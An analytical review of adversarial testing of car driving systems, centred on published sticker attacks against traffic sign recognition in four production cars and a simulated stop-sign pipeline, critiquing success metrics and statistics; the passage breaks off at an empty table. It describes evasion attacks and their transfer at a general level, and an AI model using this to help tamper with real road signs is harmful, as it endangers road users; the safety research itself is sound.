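# Adversarial testing of commercial driving systems: which systems are tested and what counts as a successful attack

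## How driving systems perceive the road, and the levels at which an attack can succeed

Adversarial testing of a driving system means deliberately giving it misleading input and recording what goes wrong. Testers put stickers on traffic signs, shine lights into cameras, fire laser pulses at sensors or build obstacles that look like open road. The testers include university security researchers, journalists and the organisations that rate new cars for safety. They may test a single piece of image-recognition software or a car bought from a dealer, and they may count one misread video frame or a collision as a failure. Two tests of the same sticker can therefore produce different results even if neither tester made a mistake.

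### Driver assistance and robotaxis

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, summarised in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in driving systems. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 system controls both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and comma.ai's open-source openpilot are Level 2 systems. Here, "driver assistance" means Level 2 and below. At Level 3, drivers may look away under set conditions but must respond when the system signals them to take over.

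A robotaxi works at Level 4, which means it needs no driver but operates only within limits such as a mapped district. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in the United States and China. The difference matters to testers because the rest of a robotaxi's system has to catch errors that a person is supposed to catch in a Level 2 car.

### One obstacle, from sensor to brakes

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane ahead of a car that carries cameras, LiDAR and radar. The camera records a colour image of the van. The LiDAR sends out laser pulses, times their return and so builds a cloud of points in three dimensions. The radar sends out radio waves, and the echoes give the van's distance and its speed relative to the car. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the three sensors like this:

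| Sensor | Cost | Colour | At night | In rain | In fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low | Yes | Medium | Poor | Poor |
| LiDAR | High | None | High | Medium | Poor |
| Radar | Medium | None | High | High | High |

Radar gives a coarse picture, although it looks like the safe choice in that table. It is less sensitive to stationary objects and gets only a weak reflection from pedestrians, according to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Metal strengthens the echo, while wood is virtually transparent to radar, according to *AD$^2$* (2026). Radar therefore detects a van more easily than a wooden mock-up of one. Only the camera can read a traffic sign, because the other sensors don't capture its wording or colour.

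The next step is detection, in which a neural network takes each camera frame and returns boxes around objects, each with a label ("car", "stop sign") and a confidence score. One-pass detectors, such as the YOLO family, are faster but less accurate than two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN. In their basic form, both types process one frame at a time.

The software then combines the sensors' data, a step called sensor fusion. Wei and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges the raw data, from feature-level fusion, which merges the patterns a network has extracted from each sensor's data, and late fusion, which merges finished detections. If the camera image is corrupted, a system with late fusion can still detect the van independently through its LiDAR branch, but it needs a rule to resolve the conflict between the two results. In early and feature-level fusion, the bad camera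 data mix with the good LiDAR data before the system detects any objects.

Tracking links the detections over time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual logic with two numbers, *H* and *R*. The tracker creates a track for an object after *H* consecutive detections and deletes it after *R* consecutive misses. Apollo, an open driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu, uses an *H* of 4 and an *R* of 6. Autoware.AI, another open stack, uses 3 and 5, and one research tracker uses 4 and 40. At 20 frames a second, Apollo's tracker deletes a track after 0.3 seconds without a detection, and the research tracker after two seconds. If the detector loses the van for three frames, Apollo's tracker keeps the van's track, so the miss doesn't reach the planner.

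The planner uses the tracks to predict how other road users will move, then sets a path and speed for the car. In this case, the path ends behind the van. A controller turns the plan into brake commands. In the setup that Wang and colleagues used, a car needs around 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and around 20 metres from 35 mph. If the system first detects an object within that distance, it is too late to prevent the failure, but missing the object when it is much farther away may make no difference.

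Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, drop this division of labour and use one neural network to map sensor data directly to driving commands. Autoware's developers now offer a modular stack, an end-to-end stack and a hybrid that runs both side by side (*Open-source Physical AI*). Car makers are still working out how to test end-to-end systems. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at one long-established car company to rate twelve open questions about testing, and the two that scored highest (4.40 out of 5) both concerned these systems. An end-to-end network need not produce an output labelled "stop sign", so attack testers may have no missed detections to count and may have to measure changes in steering or speed instead.

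### Attacking software that the tester cannot open

The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "evasion attack" for altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, often with a change too small for a person to notice. On the road, the alteration has to work at different distances and angles and in different weather, so testers usually print something visible, such as a patch or a poster. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there.

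Engineers in industry do not take every such attack seriously. The engineers Song and colleagues consulted questioned whether changes to individual pixels correspond to anything a real camera captures. But they found an attack with a patterned T-shirt highly relevant, because they had already seen cases where clothing blended into the background and the software missed part or all of the pedestrian.

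How a tester designs the pattern depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the tester knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate which change to the image does most to suppress the detection. A black-box tester sees only how the system behaves. This is a mild handicap against an online image classifier, because the attacker can submit variants of an image and see the output for each. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. On a production vehicle, each query would require printing another sign and driving past it, and the tester would see only a dashboard icon or some braking, with no confidence score.

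Testers therefore compute the pattern on a surrogate, a public detection model to which they have white-box access. They then print the pattern and drive the closed system past it. If the closed system also fails, the attack has transferred. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* because commercial sign-recognition software is closed and there is no effective general method for reverse-engineering it.

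Attacks can transfer between models because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. A failed transfer is therefore hard to interpret, because the car's software may be robust or the surrogate may have been too different from it.

### What testers can test

The possible test subjects differ in how much a tester can look inside and in how closely they resemble a car on the road.

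| Test subject | Access | Realism | Price and safety | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection model | Full, if public | Low: no tracking, planning or braking | Cheap, no road risk | Exact on stored images |
| Sensor | Raw output; internal processing often closed | Real hardware, but no driving software | Price of the unit; bench tests possible | Good under controlled conditions |
| Aftermarket device | Usually closed | Real product, though not the car's own system | Cheaper than a car | Good while the software stays the same |
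| Open driving stack | Full | Whole chain, but not what most customers drive | Cheap and safe in simulation, expensive on a test car | High in simulation, lower on the road |
| Production vehicle | Almost none | Highest | Price of a car, plus a safe place to crash it | Poor: weather, light and software updates vary |

Production vehicles are what people actually drive, but their closed software makes experimental results harder to explain and reproduce, according to *A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed* (Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues, VehicleSec 2025). If a car fails to stop at a doctored stop sign, an outside tester may be unable to tell whether the detector missed the sign, the tracker dropped it or the planner had no rule for it. A software update may also change how the car behaves, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

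Their alternative was to install Autoware on a car that accepts electronic steering and brake commands, so that they could follow an attack through every stage. This gives both access and real hardware, but Shen and colleagues estimate that a real test vehicle costs about $250,000, not including the test track and the engineers' time. Upkeep adds to that cost. *Driving On* (Meka, Gutha and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of keeping such a car running as the open software's interfaces change between versions.

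Cheaper substitutes have drawbacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tests attacks on miniature cars. These are real moving hardware, but they have one camera, no sensor fusion and a speed of one to two metres per second, at which braking distance hardly matters. Another option, which needs no special hardware, is to connect openpilot to a detailed vehicle simulator, as a demonstration in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) did.

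Researchers disagree about how far to trust simulation. Shen and colleagues defended it in 2022 because the attacks they tried gave highly correlated results in an industry-grade simulator and in the physical world. Tsuruoka and colleagues cite recent studies that found gaps between the two. Both can be right. A simulator may reproduce a printed patch well and laser interference badly, so a good correlation for one type of attack is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for another.

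Industry and academia tend to test driving systems differently. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test automated driving systems. They found that 52.73% of industry respondents concentrated on real-world tests, while 62.30% of academics used simulation, probably because of cost and safety. Black-box testing was common in both groups and most common for whole systems, where 90.24% used it. About a quarter of the follow-up answers on what was lacking raised defences against attacks, and 84% of the people who gave those answers were academics.

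Academics made up 59% of the sample, so they were over-represented among the worried, but by less than the 84% suggests. The team also found many respondents through e-mail addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub, which probably favours people who work with open software. The survey is decent evidence that habits differ, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Four levels of success

A tester must also choose the level at which an attack counts as successful. Sensor-level success means the attack corrupts one sensor's data, whatever the rest of the system does. Model-level success means a perception model gives a wrong output, which testers usually count frame by frame. Function-level success means a feature delivered to the user fails, such as the speed limit display on the dashboard. Vehicle-level success means the car behaves wrongly, such as by crossing a stop line, hitting something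 or braking for no reason. The attack success rate is the share of frames or runs in which the chosen effect occurred, and whether testers count frames or runs can depend on the level.

An invented example shows how much an attack's success can differ between levels. A car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph while a tester shines a light at its camera. The camera takes 20 frames a second, so it captures 45 frames as the car travels from 45 metres to 15 metres before the stop line, where it must brake hard to stop in time. Glare spoils 38 of those frames, and the detector misses the sign in 30 of them. The tracker uses Apollo's settings, and the dashboard shows a stop icon while a track exists.

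In the first run, the detector misses the sign in the first ten frames and then finds it in four consecutive frames, enough to create a track. After that, it never misses the sign for more than five frames in a row, and deleting the track takes six. The icon stays on and the car stops at the line.

In the second run, the detector finds the sign in the first 15 frames and misses it in all of the last 30. After six missed frames, the tracker deletes the track and the icon disappears. The planner lets the car continue at 30 mph, and by the 15-metre point the car can no longer stop at the line.

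| Level | What the tester counts | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Frames with glare | 38 of 45 (84%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Model | Frames in which the detector misses the sign | 30 of 45 (67%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Function | Stop icon absent at the braking point | No | Yes |
| Vehicle | Car crosses the stop line | No | Yes |

A tester who reports only the model-level figure would describe the two drives identically, because they differ in the order of their misses and a percentage of frames does not show order.

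Small changes to the setup would change the results again. If the tester used a sticker instead of the light, the attack would not succeed at the sensor level, because the camera would record the altered sign correctly. A car with spatial memorisation keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so the icon would stay on in the second run as well. Where sign recognition only informs the driver, the icon can fail while the driver reads the real sign and stops, so the attack succeeds at the function level but not at the vehicle level. A robotaxi's detailed map may already contain the stop line. If the hidden object were the broken-down van, LiDAR or radar might still detect it, or automatic emergency braking might activate, so the tester would have to say whether these systems were switched on.

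Vehicle-level measures can also mislead. One practitioner told Liao and colleagues that "A good metric does not equal a good driving performance", and gave the example of a system that has few collisions in testing because it often brakes hard, which makes rear-end crashes more likely. Such a system would score well on a test that counts only missed obstacles.

For years, most published work tested only the model under attack. Of the attack and defence evaluations that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022, 74.6% measured only the targeted component. For camera-based object detection, the most heavily studied target, only 7.4% tested how the vehicle would behave. The survey also cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone could succeed in up to 98% of frames and still fail to disrupt object tracking.

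## Traffic sign attacks on four production cars

Earlier tests of sign attacks on production vehicles each covered a single car, so they do not show how common this vulnerability is. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs could consistently fool a commercial recognition system on the road. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reported that an unnamed "brand-new vehicle" passed an altered speed limit sign without displaying the limit.

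Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four production vehicles in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. Most of the attacks had no effect on the cars. They also found that three of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, and they proposed two new measures of success that account for this. The low success rate is well supported for the conditions they tested, but their explanation for it has much less support.

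### Choosing the cars

The researchers started from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found that 13 of them offered camera-based sign recognition. They then borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, and their choice probably depended on which cars were available.

The researchers call the four cars C1 to C4 and do not say which is which. They name five models, one of which they did not test: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed to this anonymity with the manufacturers when they disclosed the results. As a result, a Sentra owner cannot learn whether the Sentra is the car that failed, and a laboratory that wanted to repeat the failure might have to test all five models.

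Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to "at least 33.2%" of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Americans bought about 15.6 million new vehicles that year, and at most 13.3 million of them had sign recognition. The five named brands sold about 4.4 million vehicles, which is 33.2% of 13.3 million.

The words "at least" are not justified, because both the 4.4 million and the 13.3 million are upper limits. If fewer than 13.3 million vehicles had the function, the calculation could understate the share. But the 4.4 million counts every vehicle the five brands sold, including any without sign recognition and any whose software differs from that of the tested model, and counting those vehicles would overstate the share.

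The estimate also counts five brands, but the researchers tested cars from only four. If the untested car is the Toyota, the share drops to about 19%. A lower limit has to hold whichever car is the decoy, so these sales figures could support a lower limit of at most 19%, and only if one Sentra can represent every Nissan. The estimate could also be too low, because brands that buy cameras and software from the same supplier may share a weakness. Readers can at least tell that the four tested cars are common ones, which they couldn't tell from a test of one unnamed car.

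### Three attacks in thirty combinations

The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, because the function cannot work if the car does not detect the sign. They looked for attacks that had already transferred from one model to another outdoors and found three: RP2, SIB and FTE. The version of RP2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) puts two printed rectangles on a stop sign. SIB dates from 2019, and FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*.

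None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original authors. On the surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. The rebuilt FTE reached 98.7%, compared with 98.8%, and the rebuilt SIB reached 84.5%, up from 60.5%. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed, although a rebuilt attack can match the original on its surrogate and still transfer less well.

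The researchers generated each of the three attacks on two surrogates, the one-pass detector YOLO v5 and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. With three runs for each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pair, the cars drove past altered signs 90 times. In 15 further runs past unaltered signs, the cars recognised the sign every time.

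The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to keep lighting conditions similar. They placed a stop sign or a 25 mph sign where US traffic law would put it and started each run about 50 metres away, too far for the car to detect a normal sign. They drove at 5 mph, the fastest the car park allowed.

| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, limit | C3, limit | C4, limit |
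|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

Two combinations worked, both on C2's stop sign function, and they worked in every run. The attacks' ranking on public models did not predict the results on these cars. RP2, which had the worst transfer record in the original papers, was one of the two that succeeded. FTE failed in all ten of its combinations, although it had earlier succeeded on a car.

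The overall success rate is 2 in 30, or 6.67%. That average gives equal weight to patterns that an attacker would discard and to the ones an attacker would keep. The same runs give quite different figures under other ways of counting:

| What is counted | Successes |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Combinations with a stop sign | 2 of 12 (16.7%) |
| Combinations with a speed limit sign | 0 of 18 (0%) |
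| Cars on which at least one pattern worked | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Stop sign functions on which at least one pattern worked | 1 of 2 (50%) |

For an attacker who wants to affect passing traffic in general, 6.7% is a fair summary of how often one of these patterns would work on one of these functions. The figure does not apply to an attacker who can find out which pattern works on C2, because the right sticker worked three times out of three on that car's stop sign function in those conditions. The researchers reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer.

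### The comparison with 51.6%

Wang and colleagues compare their 6.67% with the transfer rates in the original papers, which were 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%. Some of the gap comes from a difference in units, so not all of it can be taken as a measure of how much harder a real car is to fool.

The figures for RP2 and FTE are percentages of frames, not runs, and neither was measured on a car. RP2's 18.9% comes from one outdoor video, in which Faster R-CNN missed the stop sign in 47 of 249 frames. In the same paper, a poster covering the whole sign had higher success rates, 40.2% outdoors and 85.9% indoors. FTE's 89.8% is the average over four public detectors, with frame-level results from 71.0% to 97.6%. All four were trained on the same set of sign images as the surrogate, which probably made transfer easier.

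Converting a share of frames into a share of runs requires an assumption about what the rest of the system does. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* suggests that a real system would generally base its decisions on a majority of predictions, not on a few frames. Under that rule, an attack that hides the sign in 18.9% of frames fails. The original transfer result for RP2 would then count as zero, so its failure in nine of ten combinations on the cars would be unsurprising, but its success on C2 would be surprising.

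### Judging success by the dashboard

The researchers could see the cars' dashboards but not what the detectors reported in each frame, and a dashboard does not show detections as they happen. All three cars that read speed limits changed the display only when halfway past the sign. This is sensible, because a new limit starts at the sign, and a driver who saw a higher limit early might speed up too soon. C2 showed a stop sign icon once it had detected the sign and kept the icon on until the car had passed.

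Wang and colleagues recorded one result for each pass. An attack failed if the car displayed the correct sign when the driver needed to react to it, and succeeded otherwise. A speed limit had to appear as the car passed the sign, and a stop sign icon had to appear before the car passed. Counting display frames would give meaningless results, because even an unaltered speed limit sign would count as missing from the dashboard for the whole approach.

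This is function-level success, which suits a function meant to inform a driver. It doesn't show whether the car or its driver would have stopped. A 2023 study measured that by running stop sign attacks through a whole driving pipeline. The criterion also favours the car, because an attack counts as failed even if the icon first appears only five metres before the stop sign. A driver could still stop in that distance at 5 mph, but not at 30 mph, where stopping takes around 15 metres. If the researchers had required the icon to appear at braking distance for a normal approach, they might have recorded more successful attacks, but we can't tell how many from the published results.

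Map data could also have distorted the test. Some cars combine the camera's reading with speed limits stored in a map, and a limit taken from the map would make a working attack look like a failure. This probably did not happen here, because the researchers put up their own signs on a car park roof, and map data are often missing or out of date for places such as indoor sites and construction zones (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*). The timing of the display is better evidence. It changed as the car passed the researchers' sign, whose position no map could have contained, whereas a limit from the map would already have been on the dashboard.

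### A sign that stays in memory

While investigating the low success rate, the researchers ran a separate experiment with ordinary signs. They parked each car, held up a sign at the roadside ahead of it for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20 to 60 seconds, then drove the car past where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4, but not C1, behaved as if the sign were still there. A stop icon stayed on until the car had passed the spot where the sign had been, then went out. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed where the sign had been.

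Ordinary object tracking cannot explain a 60-second delay, since Wang and colleagues put its usual maximum at three seconds. These three cars seemed to use spatial memorisation, storing a sign's type and location until they had driven past it.

Memorisation makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. If a sticker hides a stop sign for most of the approach but the car detects the sign for one second at 30 metres, the icon stays on up to the stop line and the attack has failed. In an appearing attack, if the detector mistakes a poster for a speed limit sign for one second, the dashboard shows a false limit, even if the detector doesn't repeat the mistake during the rest of the approach.

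### From frames to a score for the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the shortest time for which a car must detect a sign to memorise it. The approach to the sign divides into *m* segments of length *v* × *t*, the distance the car covers in that time, and each segment gives the car one opportunity to memorise the sign.

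Let *f*₁ be the attack's success rate in the first segment, *f*₂ its rate in the second, and so on. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment. If the segments are independent of each other, the probability of that is the product of the rates:

SysHA = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

An appearing attack needs only one success. The probability that it fails in every segment is the product of the failure rates, and SysAA is what remains:

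SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

If an attack never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, its average success rate is 50%, whether it is a hiding attack or an appearing attack. For the hiding attack, SysHA is 0 × 1, or 0%. For the appearing attack, SysAA is 1 − (1 × 0), or 100%.

With the same rates in each segment, SysHA can never be higher than SysAA, and the gap widens quickly as segments are added. With five segments at 50% each, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA is about 97%. The gap is 93.75 percentage points, which matches the 93.8 points the researchers give as an example of how large it can be.

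The formulas can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In road tests for *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the hiding attack succeeded in 96.5% of frames and the appearing attack in 60.5%. If those rates held evenly over four segments, the hiding attack would have a SysHA of 86.6% and the appearing attack a SysAA of 97.6%. Wang and colleagues found such reversals when they rescored earlier work. They also found that some design improvements had raised the frame-level rate by more than 20 percentage points but the new score by only about one point.

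### How far to trust the 6.6%

The rescoring lowered some results drastically. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its SysHA was 6.6%. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. If an approach lasts three seconds and a car needs one second to memorise a sign, the attack's success rates in the three one-second segments could be 90%, 70% and 10.4%. The average is then 56.8%, but the product is 6.6% because one low rate is enough to make it low.

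The result depends heavily on *t*, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows what *t* is. One second of exposure was enough in the memorisation experiment, but the researchers tried nothing shorter, so one second is only an upper limit. If the true value is half a second, the same three-second approach has six segments. Keeping the same invented rates, each now counts twice:

| Time needed to memorise a sign | Segments | SysHA if segments are independent | SysHA if segments are fully linked |
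|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 6 | 0.43% | 10.4% |
| 0.25 seconds | 12 | 0.002% | 10.4% |

The last column does not assume that the segments are independent. The segments of one approach share the same sticker, light and camera, so an attack that works in one is more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, every attack that gets through the hardest segment also gets through all the others. The probability of success is then the lowest rate in the row, 10.4%, however finely the approach is divided. The real probability could lie anywhere between these columns. The higher value is about 24 times the lower one at half a second, and several thousand times at a quarter of a second.

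Another problem is that the formula treats *f*, a share of frames, as the probability that the car fails to memorise the sign in that segment. If the attack spoils 18 of the 20 frames in a one-second segment, the formula gives it a 90% chance of success. But the attack is almost certain to succeed if the car needs a full second of unbroken detection, and almost certain to fail if a single good frame is enough. SysHA gives a result between these two outcomes and doesn't correspond to either rule.

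A hiding attack on a car that remembers signs can still fail if the car detects the sign just once. But these caveats make SysHA better for showing the direction of the effect than for predicting how often a given sticker will fool a given car. The 6.6% is a calculated score for one attack on a public model, while the 6.67% from the road tests is a share of 30 combinations tested on cars, so their similarity is a coincidence.

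A car's speed also affects how many chances it has to memorise a sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and about four and a half at 25 mph. If a sign is legible for the whole distance and memorising it takes one second, the slow car has 22 chances and the fast car has four. To succeed in half of all runs, an attack would need a success rate of about 97% in each one-second segment at 5 mph, and about 84% at 25 mph. If memorisation matters as much as the researchers think, the car park's speed limit made their tests unusually hard for hiding attacks, and the same stickers might do better on a real street.

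### Does memorisation explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation "one potential major factor" in the low success rate, and the results from the four cars support that caution. None of the six stop sign patterns worked on C1, although it was the only car without memorisation and so should have been the easiest to fool. The only car on which any attack worked was C2, which had memorisation.

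The pattern across the four cars does not support the memorisation explanation, and a simpler explanation is that the attacks did not transfer. But four cars are too few to refute it. C1 may have a better detector, and C2 might have failed in more than two combinations without memorisation. The scoring rule may also play a part. If an icon that appears briefly before the car reaches the stop sign counts as a correct display, a car without memory can pass the test almost as easily as a car with it.

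An attack can fail to transfer to a commercial system for reasons other than spatial memory. If C3's detector reads an altered 25 mph sign correctly in every frame, the display will be right whether or not C3 has such memory. Public models, which have none, often resist attacks designed on other models. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack from the SIB work on eight public detectors, using 1,000 composite images. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for, but in 0.5% to 20.4% on the other seven. These rates do not apply directly to hiding attacks, which tend to transfer better than appearing attacks, but they show that a drop this large can occur without memorisation.

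C2's stop sign function failed in two combinations and its speed limit function in none, which also fits this account. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune accuracy differently for different signs, which would be a difference in the detector, not in the memory.

A tester could adapt the memorisation experiment to separate the two explanations on C2, C3 and C4. In each run, the tester would park the car at a different distance from an altered sign, uncover the sign for about a second, cover it again and drive past. If the car displayed the sign in every run, the attack never transferred. If the car displayed it in only one or two runs, the attack fooled the detector at most distances, and memorisation caused it to fail overall. Until someone does this, failed transfer is the simpler explanation for most of the zeros in the table, and memorisation plausibly contributed to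 some of them.

### What three runs can establish

Each zero in the table is the result of three runs. If a sticker's true success rate on a car is *p*, the probability that it fails all three times is (1 − *p*)³, which is still 5% when *p* is 63%. By the usual one-sided 95% standard, then, zero successes in three runs is compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. The two positive results are equally imprecise, because three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%.

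More runs would reduce the uncertainty slowly. Ten consecutive failures would bring the upper limit down to 26%, and getting it below 5% would take 59 consecutive failures. Testing all 30 combinations that many times would require 1,770 drives across the car park.

Wang and colleagues say that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all three runs gave the same result, so the variance is zero. They say that more than 30 attempts per combination might produce some variance, but they could not afford that many outdoor runs. They add that earlier studies tried each attack only once. Cost is a fair reason for the small number of runs, and three are better than one. Their argument about variance is weaker, because the limits in the previous paragraph come from the binomial distribution and need no estimate of variance. The researchers could have printed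 those limits beside each result.

The average success rates are much more certain than the rates for individual combinations. The 18 speed limit combinations had no successes in 54 runs. If the runs are independent, the average true success rate over those combinations is below about 5.4%, even if the rates differ between combinations. For C1's stop sign function, with 18 runs, the corresponding limit is about 15%. Readers can be fairly confident that these attacks rarely work on speed limit recognition in these cars under these conditions, but not that a particular combination, such as FTE made on YOLO v5 and tested on C3, never works.

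The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the runs were independent. The three runs of each combination used the same attack design on the same car, in deliberately similar light. Each combination also succeeded in either all three runs or none, which suggests that the outcome depended on the match between pattern and detector and very little on chance. If so, repeating a run in the same conditions adds less information than the calculation implies. Testing on a second afternoon, on a cloudy day or with a freshly printed sticker would probably have taught the researchers more than a fourth run.

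### Later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the hiding tests on production vehicles. The closest study, by Ma and colleagues, shares two authors with the NDSS paper and tests the opposite attack, which makes a car detect a sign that isn't there. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or advertising but that a detector takes for a traffic sign. They then drove two production vehicles past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each scenario, while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. An attack succeeded if the display showed the false sign, which was either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, following the earlier study's protocol. The overall success rate was 97%.

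The jump from 6.67% to 97% is what one would expect from SysHA and SysAA, since an appearing attack has to work only once. But the new pictures also transferred far better, with an average success rate of 82.7% on eight public detectors, against 17.0% for the SIB pattern. Good transfer could have produced the 97% without memorisation. Ma and colleagues did not try a hiding attack on the same two cars, so their result doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

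Their work also shows that whether an attack counts as successful can depend heavily on assuming that the system remembers signs. At night, the fake stop sign fooled the public detector in only 47.8% of frames, but they argue that spatial memorisation would raise the success rate to 100% for the whole recognition system. This is an inference from the earlier study, in which one of the four cars had no such memory.

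In simulation, a car stopped for the new fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older patterns. The paper attributes this to the car detecting the older patterns only at close range, too late to affect its decision. Under SysAA, an attack gets full credit if it works in any single segment. This is reasonable for a dashboard icon, but a false sign detected in the last few metres may have no effect on braking.

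The publicity for the NDSS study did not clearly distinguish between the two kinds of attack. A press release from UC Irvine (2025), where the lead author had done the work, said that stickers could make vehicles miss real signs and see signs that did not exist. The researchers had tested only the hiding of real signs on the four cars. They based their conclusion that fake signs are easier, which the lead author repeats in the release, on the formulas and on public models. The release also refers to "driverless" vehicles and cites the number of Waymo's weekly robotaxi rides, although all four vehicles tested were ordinary consumer cars.

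Research on new sign attacks still relies heavily on recognition models. At the same symposium a year later, Zimmer and colleagues presented an attack that projects infrared patterns onto signs, and reported success rates of up to 100%. Some of their tests were run from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They ran the images through recognition models rather than a production vehicle's closed system, and assumed the target relies on vision alone. It is unknown whether C2, C3 or C4 would still show the right sign on the dashboard under this attack.

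## Stop sign attacks run through a whole driving pipeline

Wang and colleagues had already measured whether sign-hiding attacks make a car run a stop sign in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023. They ran published attacks through a simulated driving pipeline, and the car never crossed the stop line. After they redesigned the attacks, the car crossed the line in most runs. All five authors later worked on the four-car study, which tested the original attack designs.

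### A car assembled from parts

The researchers collected the detection data on a real road. They placed full-size printouts of altered stop signs at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which no car does in normal traffic. The researchers divided the approach into nine distance ranges and ran at least 400 frames from each through a detector to get a detection rate for each range.

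The driving took place in a simulator, SVL. In each frame the simulator supplied a correct detection of the stop sign, and the researchers' software randomly discarded some of these detections to match the miss rate measured on the road. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of the frames filmed at a given distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a Kalman filter tracker, which predicts where an object should appear next and matches new detections to the prediction. A planner from Baidu's Apollo decided when to brake, and a speed controller of the type used in openpilot carried out the plan.

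This arrangement avoids the question of whether a simulator can draw a printed sign realistically. Shen and colleagues had tested that for one stop sign attack by comparing the detector's confidence scores in the simulator with those from 20 real drives. The average correlation was 0.75, but they did not compare the car's braking. The arrangement also let Wang and colleagues swap detectors, repeat runs and see at which stage an attack failed.

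The main limitation is that the test car is not a commercial product. It had a single camera, no driver, none of openpilot's safety functions and no memory of signs beyond the tracker's. Each attack was also tested on the type of detector it was designed for, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether attacks transfer to other types. Poor transfer is the most likely reason why most attacks failed on the four production vehicles.

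The measure of success was the violation rate:

violation rate = runs in which the car crosses the stop line ÷ all runs

This is vehicle-level success, and each run counts once, however many frames the detector missed.

### Five attacks and no violations

The researchers picked the strongest published attack for each of four detectors and added a second attack for YOLO v3. They drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common speeds on roads with stop signs. They did ten runs at each speed and varied the starting position.

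| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Normal sign missed | Difference (points) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
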